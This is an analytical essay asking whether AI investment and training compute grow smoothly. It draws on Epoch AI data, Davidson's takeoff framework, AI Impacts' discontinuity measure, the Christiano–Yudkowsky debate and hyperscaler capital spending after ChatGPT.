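# Do AI investment and compute grow steadily once AI shows what it can do?

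## What are the inputs to AI capability, and what would make them smooth?

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, get their abilities from training. A company runs a learning algorithm over a very large body of data, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. What the finished system can do depends on the inputs to its development. The inputs considered here are money, the chips it buys, the algorithms, and the labour of the researchers who improve both algorithms and chips.

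The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000 in all. Growth looks just as steady over a longer period. In 2022 Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models of all kinds had grown by a factor of about 4 a year since 2010. Two years later, with three times as many estimates in its database, it found a factor of 4.1.

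A trend that survives a tripling of the data is hard to resist extending, and many forecasts do extend it. The reasoning behind them is short:

1. Capability is a smooth function of the inputs.
2. The inputs grow smoothly.
3. So capability grows smoothly.

"Smooth" has a looser meaning here than in mathematics. A quantity grows smoothly if its growth rate each year is close to that of the previous few years, so that it follows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. The relation between inputs and capability is smooth if slightly more input always brings slightly more capability.

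People do dispute the claim about that relation. Some expect a single insight to carry AI a long way at once. But grant it, and the argument still needs the claim that inputs grow smoothly, which gets far less scrutiny. Write capability as C = f(x), where x is the input. The speed of C is then the slope of f multiplied by the speed of x. However gentle the slope of f, if x suddenly speeds up, C speeds up with it. (By how much is a separate matter, and depends on how steep f is.)

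### Splitting training compute into factors

It helps to know where a jump could get in. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder then known as Open Philanthropy, used bookkeeping that serves well for this. It starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find algorithms that need half the operations for the same result, effective compute doubles though nobody has bought a chip. Davidson then split the dollars behind the largest training run into world spending on computation and the fraction that this one run takes. Leave the algorithms aside, and what remains is an identity:

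training compute of the largest run = world spending on AI chips × computation per dollar × share used by that run

This holds by definition. Research labour does not appear in it because researchers act through the other terms. Chip designers raise computation per dollar, and algorithm researchers raise the efficiency that turns training compute into effective compute. Data does not appear either, and Davidson lists its absence among the limitations of his framework. Chips last for years, so a run draws on the compute stock (all the chips installed and working at the time), not just this year's purchases. "World spending" therefore has to mean the cost of using all those chips for a year.

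Epoch AI divides the same quantity differently, into the number of chips in the cluster, the computing power of each chip and the length of the run. Longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018. In the identity above, a longer run counts as a larger share of the world's computation, because running the same chips for twice as long uses twice as much of it.

Yearly growth in training compute is the product of growth in world spending, computation per dollar, and the largest run's share of the total. Suppose that in one year spending doubles and computation per dollar rises by half. If the share also rises by half, training compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5. If the share triples instead, the factor is 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. If the share has reached its ceiling, the factor is only 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3, even though spending and computation per dollar are growing as fast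 as before. Davidson's simplest model shows the same effect. With human investment alone, effective compute first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 5), then by about 0.4 (a factor of 2.5) once the share can rise no further.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of leading training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Together these imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured 5. Some of that agreement is luck, because the chip figure starts only in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020.

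The first two factors also have yearly values. Epoch AI estimated how much the world spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and how much performance the average dollar bought. Adding up the quarters, and multiplying the two growth factors for the last column, gives:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
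|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | ×3.1 | ×1.23 | ×3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | ×1.6 | ×1.91 | ×3.1 |

The last column looks fairly steady. The two columns that produce it don't. Growth in spending roughly halved, and just then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which gave far more performance for the money. Before that, from 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar had crept up by only 6% a year. Had Blackwell arrived a year earlier, with the other numbers unchanged, computing power sold would have grown 5.9 times in 2024 and 2.0 times in 2025. So one thing that can make training compute look smooth is that its factors happen to jump at different times, and nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so. (The estimates are rough. They use one price for most chips and count chips sold, some of which were not yet running.)

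### Steps, changes of slope and steep trends

"Sudden" covers several different things, and forecasts go wrong when they run them together. Take an input that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and compare three other histories:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
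| Change of slope | 1 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Steady but steep | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A step is a sudden change in level. The input grows tenfold in year 3, then goes back to doubling, and stays at five times the old trend. A change of slope is a lasting change in the growth rate. The input goes from doubling to growing tenfold every year, so the gap to the old trend keeps widening. In the bottom row, growth is enormous but never changes suddenly, so extending the trend from the first two years would have predicted every later number correctly.

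At year 3, though, the step and the change of slope have produced identical numbers, so someone with data only up to that point can't tell which is under way. The two forecasts for year 5 differ by a factor of 25.

Growth can also slow. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI notes that this slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next chips, which makes it a real example of the year-3 problem.

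The steep row matters because people take "smooth" to mean "slow". In a companion post to his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Even assuming continuous progress with no kinks, he gave about a 15% chance that it would take less than a year. Smooth inputs would make AI progress easier to predict, but they wouldn't necessarily leave people much time.

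### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Many people in this debate use a measure from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, to decide how large a departure from trend must be to count as a "discontinuity". The group took up the question because arguments about sudden AI progress had stalled. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) listed reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI and admitted that she did not yet find any of them very compelling. The group's historical work examines how often other technologies have jumped.

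AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity as the number of years the old trend would have needed to deliver the same gain, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The years that passed are subtracted so that a field that stands still for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once records no discontinuity.

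AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, 20 of which contained at least one jump of ten years or more ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large. It chose trends that were likely to contain jumps, so it treats the 20 out of 38 as a loose upper bound on how common they are. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and, in its judgment, a clear break with a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The AI cases were less abrupt, and ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump of even ten years.

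Several of the jumps marked the start of a faster trend. The Fairey Delta 2, a jet that broke the airspeed record in 1956, was 19 years ahead of trend, and records then rose by 129 miles an hour each year, up from 16. A new superconducting material in 1987 was 140 years ahead, and the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. By convention, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and adopts a new, faster one after two in a row.

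The choice of trend line is also a judgment, and it can determine the result. The SS Great Eastern, a huge British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead if ship sizes were already on an accelerating (hyperbolic) curve.

For AI inputs the measure has a more awkward feature. When a trend is exponential, the number of years is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The tenfold leap in the table above equals 3.3 years of doubling, and one year passed, so it scores 2.3 years and counts as nothing. The faster the old trend, the worse this gets. At Epoch's current growth rates, to be ten years ahead of trend would mean being above it by a factor of:

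- 54 for chip performance per dollar;
- about 9,500 for the computing power of chips sold each quarter;
- nearly 10 million for training compute.

No plausible burst of spending comes near the last of these. A training run ten times larger than the trend predicts would shock the industry, but it would be a discontinuity of only 1.4 years. So the absence of a ten-year discontinuity in an AI input is very weak evidence that the input is smooth enough to forecast with. It is safer to state a jump both as a factor above trend and as years of progress.

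### Inputs set from outside, and inputs that respond

A growth rate in a forecasting model is exogenous if the modeller sets it, usually by extending a past trend, and nothing in the model can alter it. It is endogenous if the model calculates it from other quantities in the model. The Bio Anchors report, the earlier forecast that Davidson built on, assumed smooth inputs by treating progress in algorithms and in hardware as steady exponentials.

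Davidson's model treats the inputs to AI capability as endogenous. Research spending drives progress in algorithms and chips, and it rises faster once governments and large companies recognise what AI is worth (he calls this the wake-up). AI systems also take over a growing part of the research. In the model, better AI therefore brings in more money and research labour, which lead to better AI.

An input can respond to AI progress and still grow smoothly. If investors add a little money each time AI gets a little better, the loop produces smoothly accelerating growth. Some inputs also respond slowly even when the money arrives suddenly. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of computation per dollar. If growth in annual research spending jumped overnight from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending would at first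 grow only slightly faster, because decades of earlier spending dominate the total. Its growth rate would pass 10% only after about eight years. On this estimate, growth in computation per dollar would rise from 25% to 50% a year over those eight years, rather than jumping straight to 85%.

Nothing similar steadies the share of the world's chips that one training run uses, because a company or government can change how it uses existing machines within a month. Spending on chips is somewhere in between, since a budget can double at one board meeting but the chips still have to be manufactured.

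Another argument is that foresight smooths progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) considers the idea that more hardware might bring outsized gains. It replies that developers would then already be using a great deal of hardware, so a jump would need the opportunity itself to appear suddenly. It makes a related point with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Gun makers would know this and would put in effort until a gun that fast cost nearly a hundred times as much to make, so the buyer would see no great leap in value for money.

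AI Impacts presents this as theory and does not claim to know how well the evidence supports it. The argument is also about value for money, which stays level in the example because people become willing to spend a hundred times more. That spending, whose smoothness was already in doubt, can rise gradually if the makers see the threshold coming years ahead, but it comes all at once if they notice it late.

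## Should investors be expected to see AI's value coming?

The gun makers in that last example see the threshold coming because they know what a faster gun would be worth. Whether investors know as much about AI was in dispute well before ChatGPT. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the best-known argument that they would. Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and his essay was about "takeoff", the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. He expected a slow one. By that he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. (Doubling in four years is growth of 19% a year, against about 3% recently, so "slow" is relative.)

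### Weaker systems earn money first

Christiano argues that someone usually makes a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to make. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still be very valuable. If a company can raise X dollars to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise X/2 dollars to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect six months of absurd profits.

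The same reasoning applies to that earlier company, so investment is X/4 a year before the end, X/8 six months before that, and so on. The amounts rise over time, and each investment pays for itself at the time. Taken literally, the example means spending grows fourfold every year, which is smooth in the sense used here and also very fast.

In a 2021 written exchange, Christiano debated this question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $100 billion a year on research and development (R&D) for computer hardware and perhaps $10 billion on AI R&D. He expected spending to reach something more like trillions before AI became powerful enough to end the world, with most of it spent in hope of future profit, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions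 too. He said AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year if technology companies just redirected what they already spent on R&D.

Heavy investment is supposed to make progress smoother by drawing more teams into the field. When many well-funded teams work on a problem, they quickly find the easy improvements, leaving no huge one for a newcomer to discover. Christiano's rule of thumb was that he would be surprised if R&D spending produced something worth far more than the amount spent.

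Christiano accepted that neglected problems are different. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he estimated how far AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had jumped ahead of the trend in the board game Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on roughly ten years ahead of schedule, double his first estimate. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had spent on Go before a large laboratory took it up. Single programmers had set the earlier records.

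In Christiano's account, smooth growth in capability depends on smooth investment. He told Yudkowsky that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people went from spending $100 billion on R&D in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. His argument for smooth capability growth therefore can't be independent evidence that investment will be smooth. The case for smooth investment has to rest on the claim that investors notice AI's value while it is still small.

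### Why the early profits might not appear

Yudkowsky didn't deny that the slightly worse AI would exist, but he argued that it might not be the system that produced the exciting result "which led to a boardroom decision to go all in", which in his example meant putting $100 million into scaling the AI up. You can always look back and find a precursor with most of the same technology, but was there a company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its market value? If profit and attention don't rise in step with the technology, there is no reason to expect the series X/8, X/4, X/2.

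He also thought regulation would block much of the profit, leaving little reward for small gains in intelligence. In his view, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that cuts the day to an hour would earn very little. A digital currency 10% better than e-gold, an early online currency, would have been just as illegal. Large sums came in only once Bitcoin was different enough to get around the authorities. On this view, AI earns modestly until it is good enough to get past the obstacles, and until then there is little profit to attract investment.

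Christiano answered by listing things he thought AI could still improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, semiconductors and other parts of data centres. Some governments might refuse to let anyone build, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky conceded that if he had to bet on a leap in income, he would bet on a lightly regulated product such as Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, or artificial companions. The regulatory argument is weakest for software, an obvious first market for language models, because nobody needs a permit to buy a coding assistant.

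Yudkowsky's best evidence about investors came from financial markets. In September 2021 share prices were falling because of trouble at Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, which he had already been reading about for weeks. He said markets had also reacted late to Covid and, before the 2008 crash, to problems with American mortgages. Far more people can trade shares than can build AI systems or chip factories, so if even traders react late and wildly, there is little reason to expect wise investment to make AI's effects early and gradual.

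Christiano pointed out that the market had drifted down 2.5% over the previous two weeks and then lost 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, so more of the fall had come gradually than at once. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the wider swings in assets closer to Evergrande. A few weeks of data from one market can't settle the question. Neither of them mentioned that well-informed markets don't move smoothly either, because prices jump whenever traders learn something they did not expect. Foresight removes only the jumps that people could have predicted, so if a demonstration surprises even the experts, sensible investors will raise their spending all at once.

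Investors who foresee a boom can still misjudge which companies will gain most from it. Christiano had invested heavily in AI, but he thought that Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times cost and that competitors would erode that margin. He therefore put most of what he would have invested in Nvidia into other semiconductor companies. Over the following year, those stocks rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%, and he recorded the bet as lost.

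### How wide is the field?

Another weakness of the claim about crowding is that "crowded" depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. Very few people were working on powered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If a small team reaches human-level AI with a new technique, a defender of Christiano's rule can say that the technique was a neglected field of its own, so a jump was to be expected there. Unless someone fixes the boundary beforehand, the rule can be made to fit any outcome and is no use for forecasting.

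Christiano reasonably answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody notices it until it wins, but in a large field, people notice early and invest serious money well before it overtakes the old approach, so observers can see it catching up. He also argued that if small groups often leapt past large industries, the history of solar panels, rockets and semiconductors should be full of such leaps, but he thought they accounted for a very small share of progress. He was not certain, and in the same discussion he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own definition and 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected.

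The argument that investors will see AI's value coming works better for the field as a whole than for any one approach within it. Suppose the AI industry's spending rises from $100 billion to $125 billion in a year, and a promising technique's share of it rises from 1% to 20%. Industry spending has grown by a quarter, but spending on the technique has grown 25-fold, from $1 billion to $25 billion. If investors rush to fund any small team that shows promise, a small team is less likely to build the decisive system by itself, but the rush is still an input shock, or sudden jump in resources, for whatever they fund.

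### A forecast with steady spending built in

Ajeya Cotra, the third person in the follow-up conversation, had already made a simple spending forecast for a different purpose. Her 2020 Bio Anchors report used comparisons with biological systems, such as the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. She needed the forecast to estimate when someone could afford that much computation.

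The full text of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a best-guess path. Dollars spent on the largest training run double every 2.5 years until they reach 1% of US GDP, then grow by 3% a year. Computation per dollar also doubles every 2.5 years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. If all three double every 2.5 years, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Once spending reaches 1% of GDP, that factor drops to 1.8. Effective compute would take 11 years to grow by four orders of magnitude at the faster pace and 15 years at the slower one.

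Davidson guessed that the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $4 billion, which he described as in line with Bio Anchors. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so the ceiling of 1% is $300 billion, a little over six doublings higher. At one doubling every 2.5 years, spending would not reach it until the mid-2040s. PaLM, a large Google language model of 2022, cost an estimated $10 million to train, and getting from there to $4 billion at the same rate would take more than twenty years instead of eight. The steady doubling therefore assumes that spending first grows much faster.

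This path does not depend on what AI can do. If a laboratory showed tomorrow that its system could do a tenth of all office work, the forecast for next year's largest training run would stay the same. That simplification is defensible over several decades, when booms and lulls may cancel out, but it is much harder to defend for the few years after a striking result, and whether takeoff is fast depends on those years.

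### Davidson's wake-up

Davidson dropped the assumption that investment grows steadily. He thought governments and technology companies knew AI was important but acted as if it were worth far less than it is. Once these key actors, including militaries, recognized its value, he expected investment to rise as fast as the supply of chips and skilled people allowed, until it reached trillions of dollars a year. He thought they would recognize it at the latest when AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, but probably much sooner because of impressive demonstrations.

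His reason was the size of a gap. World output was about $85 trillion a year, and he believed that AI short of human level could double it, perhaps more than once. Against that potential he set what people were actually spending, in figures that he said he had not examined closely:

| | Rough annual amount |
|---|---|
| Sales of AI chips | $20 billion |
| R&D on AI chips | a few billion dollars |
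| Staff working on advanced AI software | $10–100 billion |
| R&D on semiconductors of all kinds | $70 billion |
| Extra output from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | $10–20 trillion |

The last row comes from two quick calculations. In the first, workers receive about half of a world output of $100 trillion, and a fifth of their share is $10 trillion. In the second, AI takes over 20% of tasks and people move to the other 80%, so each remaining task has a quarter more workers. If capital grows to match, output rises by a quarter, or about $20 trillion.

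A gap of two or three orders of magnitude suggests that investors are overlooking AI's value, but doesn't prove it. Investors care about how likely the value is to appear, how soon, and how much of it their own company will keep. Yudkowsky made the last point about Codex, whose makers might earn much less from it than it was worth to programmers once competitors arrived. Someone who gave transformative AI a 5% chance within twenty years, and expected to keep a hundredth of the gains, could find the spending in the same table about right. Davidson's argument requires such people to be mistaken and to find out fairly quickly. That follows from his view of AI, but the spending figures alone can't establish it.

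People might also recognise AI's value without making an all-out effort to build it. Christiano's essay described a world already "freaking out" about AI, and Yudkowsky responded with the example of Covid. Everyone recognised the danger, but once the rich countries had most of their own vaccines, they did not scramble to build more vaccine factories. However, a company that builds AI data centres hopes to keep the profits, while much of the benefit of a vaccine factory goes to other people. The comparison therefore gives more reason to doubt an all-out effort by governments than by investors.

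In the report's computer model, the wake-up happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which Davidson elsewhere equates with about $3 trillion a year. A critic who went through the model's code found that a formula sets how much effective compute it takes to reach this threshold and other levels below 20%. The formula uses two numbers the user chooses, the effective compute it takes to automate every task and how much less it takes to automate 20% of them. Davidson's best guesses are 10³⁶ operations for all tasks and 10,000 times fewer for the 20%.

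Suppose the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than that, and the 20% level stays where it was. The formula then makes the easiest tasks easier, so the requirement for 5% automation falls by a factor of about 12 and the wake-up comes about two and a half years sooner. It is hard to see why investors should wake up sooner because the last jobs are harder to automate. When the critic rewrote the formula so that the early tasks no longer depended on the late ones, the effect disappeared. This is a serious objection to any date the model gives for the wake-up, but not to the more basic assumption that there will be one.

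The 6% threshold also looks too high. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson judged that AI could not yet readily automate even 1% of tasks. Yet on Epoch AI's estimates, given earlier, world spending on AI chips rose from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024. Either people wake up when AI can readily automate much less than 6% of tasks, or they wake up gradually, starting with those closest to the technology.

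### What each view implied for the years after a demonstration

Suppose a convincing demonstration arrives when the largest training run costs $100 million. Bio Anchors projects that the largest run will cost $400 million five years later, with or without the demonstration. In Davidson's central guesses, spending on the largest run grows about 2.6-fold a year at first, reaching nearly $13 billion after five years if the run can keep taking a bigger share of the world's chips for that long. After that, growth falls to about 1.25-fold a year, the pace at which he thought chip production could expand. He called these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

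In the terms used earlier, that is a change of slope followed by a slowdown. But Davidson uses "dollars" here to mean something closer to the number of chips, and he leaves out the rise in chip prices that a rush of buyers would cause. So actual spending could step up even if the supply of chips did not. He also expected some inputs to respond much less. Spending on algorithm research would grow by about 25% a year after the wake-up, compared with 20% before, and new researchers can take years to become useful.

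Christiano also expected investment to increase rapidly. He mentioned speculative rises in the value of AI companies, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing, and Google alone spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. But he did not expect a product to leap from nothing to enormous value. He guessed that Codex would start quickly at under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky would not commit himself, and said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He expected big investment wherever AI could make huge profits before regulators stopped it, a view that is hard to refute but gives forecasters almost nothing to use.

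Christiano later tried to use AI revenue as evidence on the dispute. He guessed that large, general AI systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023, and thought they were on track for $10 billion within two or three years. On the slow view, revenue should pass through every level on its way to tens of trillions of dollars, while on the fast view it stops somewhere lower before a far more powerful system arrives. If the stopping point is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion on a logarithmic scale, revenue of $1 billion has passed two of the six orders of magnitude in that range. The probability of revenue getting that far was 2/3 on the fast view and close to 1 on the slow view, so the odds shift towards the slow view by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion a year, the factor would be 3.

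An obvious objection is that Christiano chose the prediction on behalf of people who hold the fast view. Someone can believe in a sudden takeoff and have no opinion about the sales of weaker systems, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Revenue of a billion dollars was also never in much doubt, because translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry and people were using poor machine translation in the 1990s. Christiano responded by asking where revenue should level off, and why it would stop at, say, $1 trillion after passing $100 billion. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks weak AI can't earn much, and it gets harder to answer each time revenue grows tenfold.

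Revenue is weaker evidence about whether investment grows smoothly. It is relevant to whether less capable systems earn money first, the starting point of Christiano's argument. But companies build data centres for the revenue they expect in several years, and that expectation can change far more in a month than sales do.

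## What did spending and training compute do after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It is probably the closest thing so far to the convincing demonstration that sets off Davidson's wake-up, so the years since are a good test of how spending and training compute respond to one. Sales of AI chips rose sharply within months. The companies that bought most of those chips first cut their total budgets slightly, then raised them enormously. The largest training runs, however, kept growing at about their old pace.

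### What the cloud companies spent

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is the best public record of the money going into AI. But it also includes Amazon's warehouses and trucks, and the companies don't publish exactly how much goes to AI.

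The companies also define capex differently. According to Epoch AI, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Oracle report only the cash they pay for property and equipment. Microsoft also counts equipment it has received but not yet paid for, and new finance leases, under which a company in effect buys equipment on credit. Those leases came to $29 billion in 2025, about a quarter of Microsoft's total capex.

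Two sources give yearly spending figures. Those from the investment company Vanguard go back to 2020, but its chart doesn't name the companies. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and counts property and equipment plus finance leases. For 2026, the table gives the four companies' own plans, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX* in October.

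| Year | Vanguard's series | Growth | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, with finance leases | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – | – | – |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | – | – |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | – | – |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | about $155 billion | – |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | $251 billion | about +62% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | $416 billion | +66% |
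| 2026 (expected) | $777 billion | +87% | $720–740 billion | +73–78% |

The exception is 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, when Vanguard's total fell. The four-company figure for 2023, a check on that fall, is reconstructed from Platformonomics' growth rates. These imply that Alphabet spent about $32 billion, Meta $28 billion, Microsoft $41 billion and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, $27 billion. The rest of Amazon spent about $30 billion in 2024. If it spent $25–30 billion in 2023, the four companies spent $153–158 billion in total, which suggests that spending was indeed flat that year.

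The companies' combined capex was flat because Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its capex by 45%, while AWS and Meta cut theirs and Alphabet's hardly changed. Google had declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT, but its construction didn't speed up much for more than a year.

After that, spending rose steeply and steadily. Epoch AI took quarterly figures for all five hyperscalers from their filings, using a single definition of spending (cash spending plus new finance leases), and found growth of 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 66–78%. Cash spending alone grew by about 70% a year, so leases don't explain the rise. The starting date makes growth look a little faster because it falls in the flat year. Measured from 2022, Vanguard's total grows by 49% a year to 2026.

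In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and more than the four companies spent in all of 2023. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* cites a *Financial Times* figure of $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Most of the difference between the two totals for 2026 comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald includes leases.

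Spending growth may even be speeding up. Epoch AI's total for the five companies was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At 72% a year, that would grow to about $205 billion by the third quarter. Four of the companies, excluding Oracle, together spent more than that.

### Chip sales jumped first

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, more than quadrupled its AI-related sales in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Yet its main customers bought many more chips that year without spending more overall.

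AI chips were still a small part of the hyperscalers' budgets. The world spent about $39 billion on them in 2023, on the estimates given earlier. If the hyperscalers bought 63% of them, matching their share of the world's AI computing power in early 2024, they spent $25 billion, or 16% of Vanguard's $154 billion figure for their capex. If their purchases had quadrupled, as Nvidia's sales did, they had spent about $6 billion on AI chips in 2022. The rest of their capex would then have fallen 15%, from $153 billion to $129 billion, roughly offsetting the increase in chip spending.

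The numbers are rough, but companies did have other spending to cut. Google did not replace equipment as it usually would, and Meta cut its total spending while shifting what remained towards AI. Companies outside the big five also mattered, as they held more than a third of AI computing power in early 2024.

A company can shift its capex toward AI chips only once. The same calculation puts the chips' share of hyperscaler capex at 31% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, so it was no longer rising quickly. In 2025, spending on chips grew 1.6-fold and capex grew 1.7-fold. The first year of the boom would not have been visible in capex alone, and extrapolating from that year's chip sales would have greatly overestimated later growth.

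Yearly totals also spread a jump over two years. Suppose quarterly chip sales quadruple during 2023, and growth then drops to 1.6-fold a year. The 2024 total is still 2.1 times the 2023 total, because most of the 2023 rise came too late to count fully in that year's total. World spending on AI chips rose 3.1-fold in 2024, so part of that increase came from the 2023 jump and part from growth during 2024.

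### Was the surge foreseen?

The companies' own decisions are the best evidence of what they expected in 2023. AWS and Meta knew as much about computing demand as anyone, and they were cutting spending. Microsoft, which had seen OpenAI's work up close, was the first to spend more. This fits the gradual recognition suggested in the last section better than general foresight among investors. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research, which tracks the cloud market, has called AI's present effect on that market "unimaginable just four years ago" in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, though he was speaking with hindsight.

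Forecasts made during the boom were also too low. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, carried a projection that spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would rise 41%, from $224 billion in 2024 to $315 billion in 2025. By Platformonomics' count, it rose 66%, from $251 billion to $416 billion. Because the two sources have different figures for 2024, it is fairer to compare growth than dollar totals, and on that basis spending came out about 18% above the forecast. The miss is more striking because whoever made the projection already had a figure for 2024.

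The companies' plans can serve as a forecast for 2026. In January, the companies planned to spend a little over $640 billion in total, 54% more than in 2025. By October, with one quarter left in the year, the planned total had risen about 14%, to $720–740 billion.

Nearly all the revisions to companies' spending plans were upward. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025) reports that in the autumn of 2025 Amazon raised its 2025 plan from $118 billion to $125 billion, and Alphabet raised its own from $75–85 billion to $91–93 billion. Microsoft had said its capex growth would slow in the coming financial year, but now said it would speed up. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that in July 2026 Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its own to $195–205 billion. The one recent cut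 was $5 billion at Microsoft, because other firms delivered capacity late. If a forecast makes good use of what people know, later revisions should go down about as often as up. These didn't, although companies may simply prefer to announce less than they expect to spend.

Extending the trend did better. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projected $770 billion for the five hyperscalers in 2026, and noted that company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth. Vanguard's figure for the year is now $777 billion. Epoch AI also projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported actual spending of $156.1 billion. One quarter is an easy test, since even a forecaster who expected half the growth rate would have missed by only about 4%.

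But the extrapolation worked because the new growth rate had been visible for more than two years. Extrapolating at the end of 2022 from growth since 2020 would have given $427 billion for 2026, a little over half the amount now expected.

Analysts now expect spending growth, which had sped up, to slow. The consensus forecast charted by Vanguard is about $1.1 trillion in 2027, a rise of 42%, and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion every year to 2030. Growth of 72% would bring the 2027 total to over $1.3 trillion. Bank of America estimates as much as $1.163 trillion for that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The companies have given no totals yet, only phrases such as "increase significantly" (Alphabet) and "meaningfully more" (Amazon). Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars for the four of them is likely.

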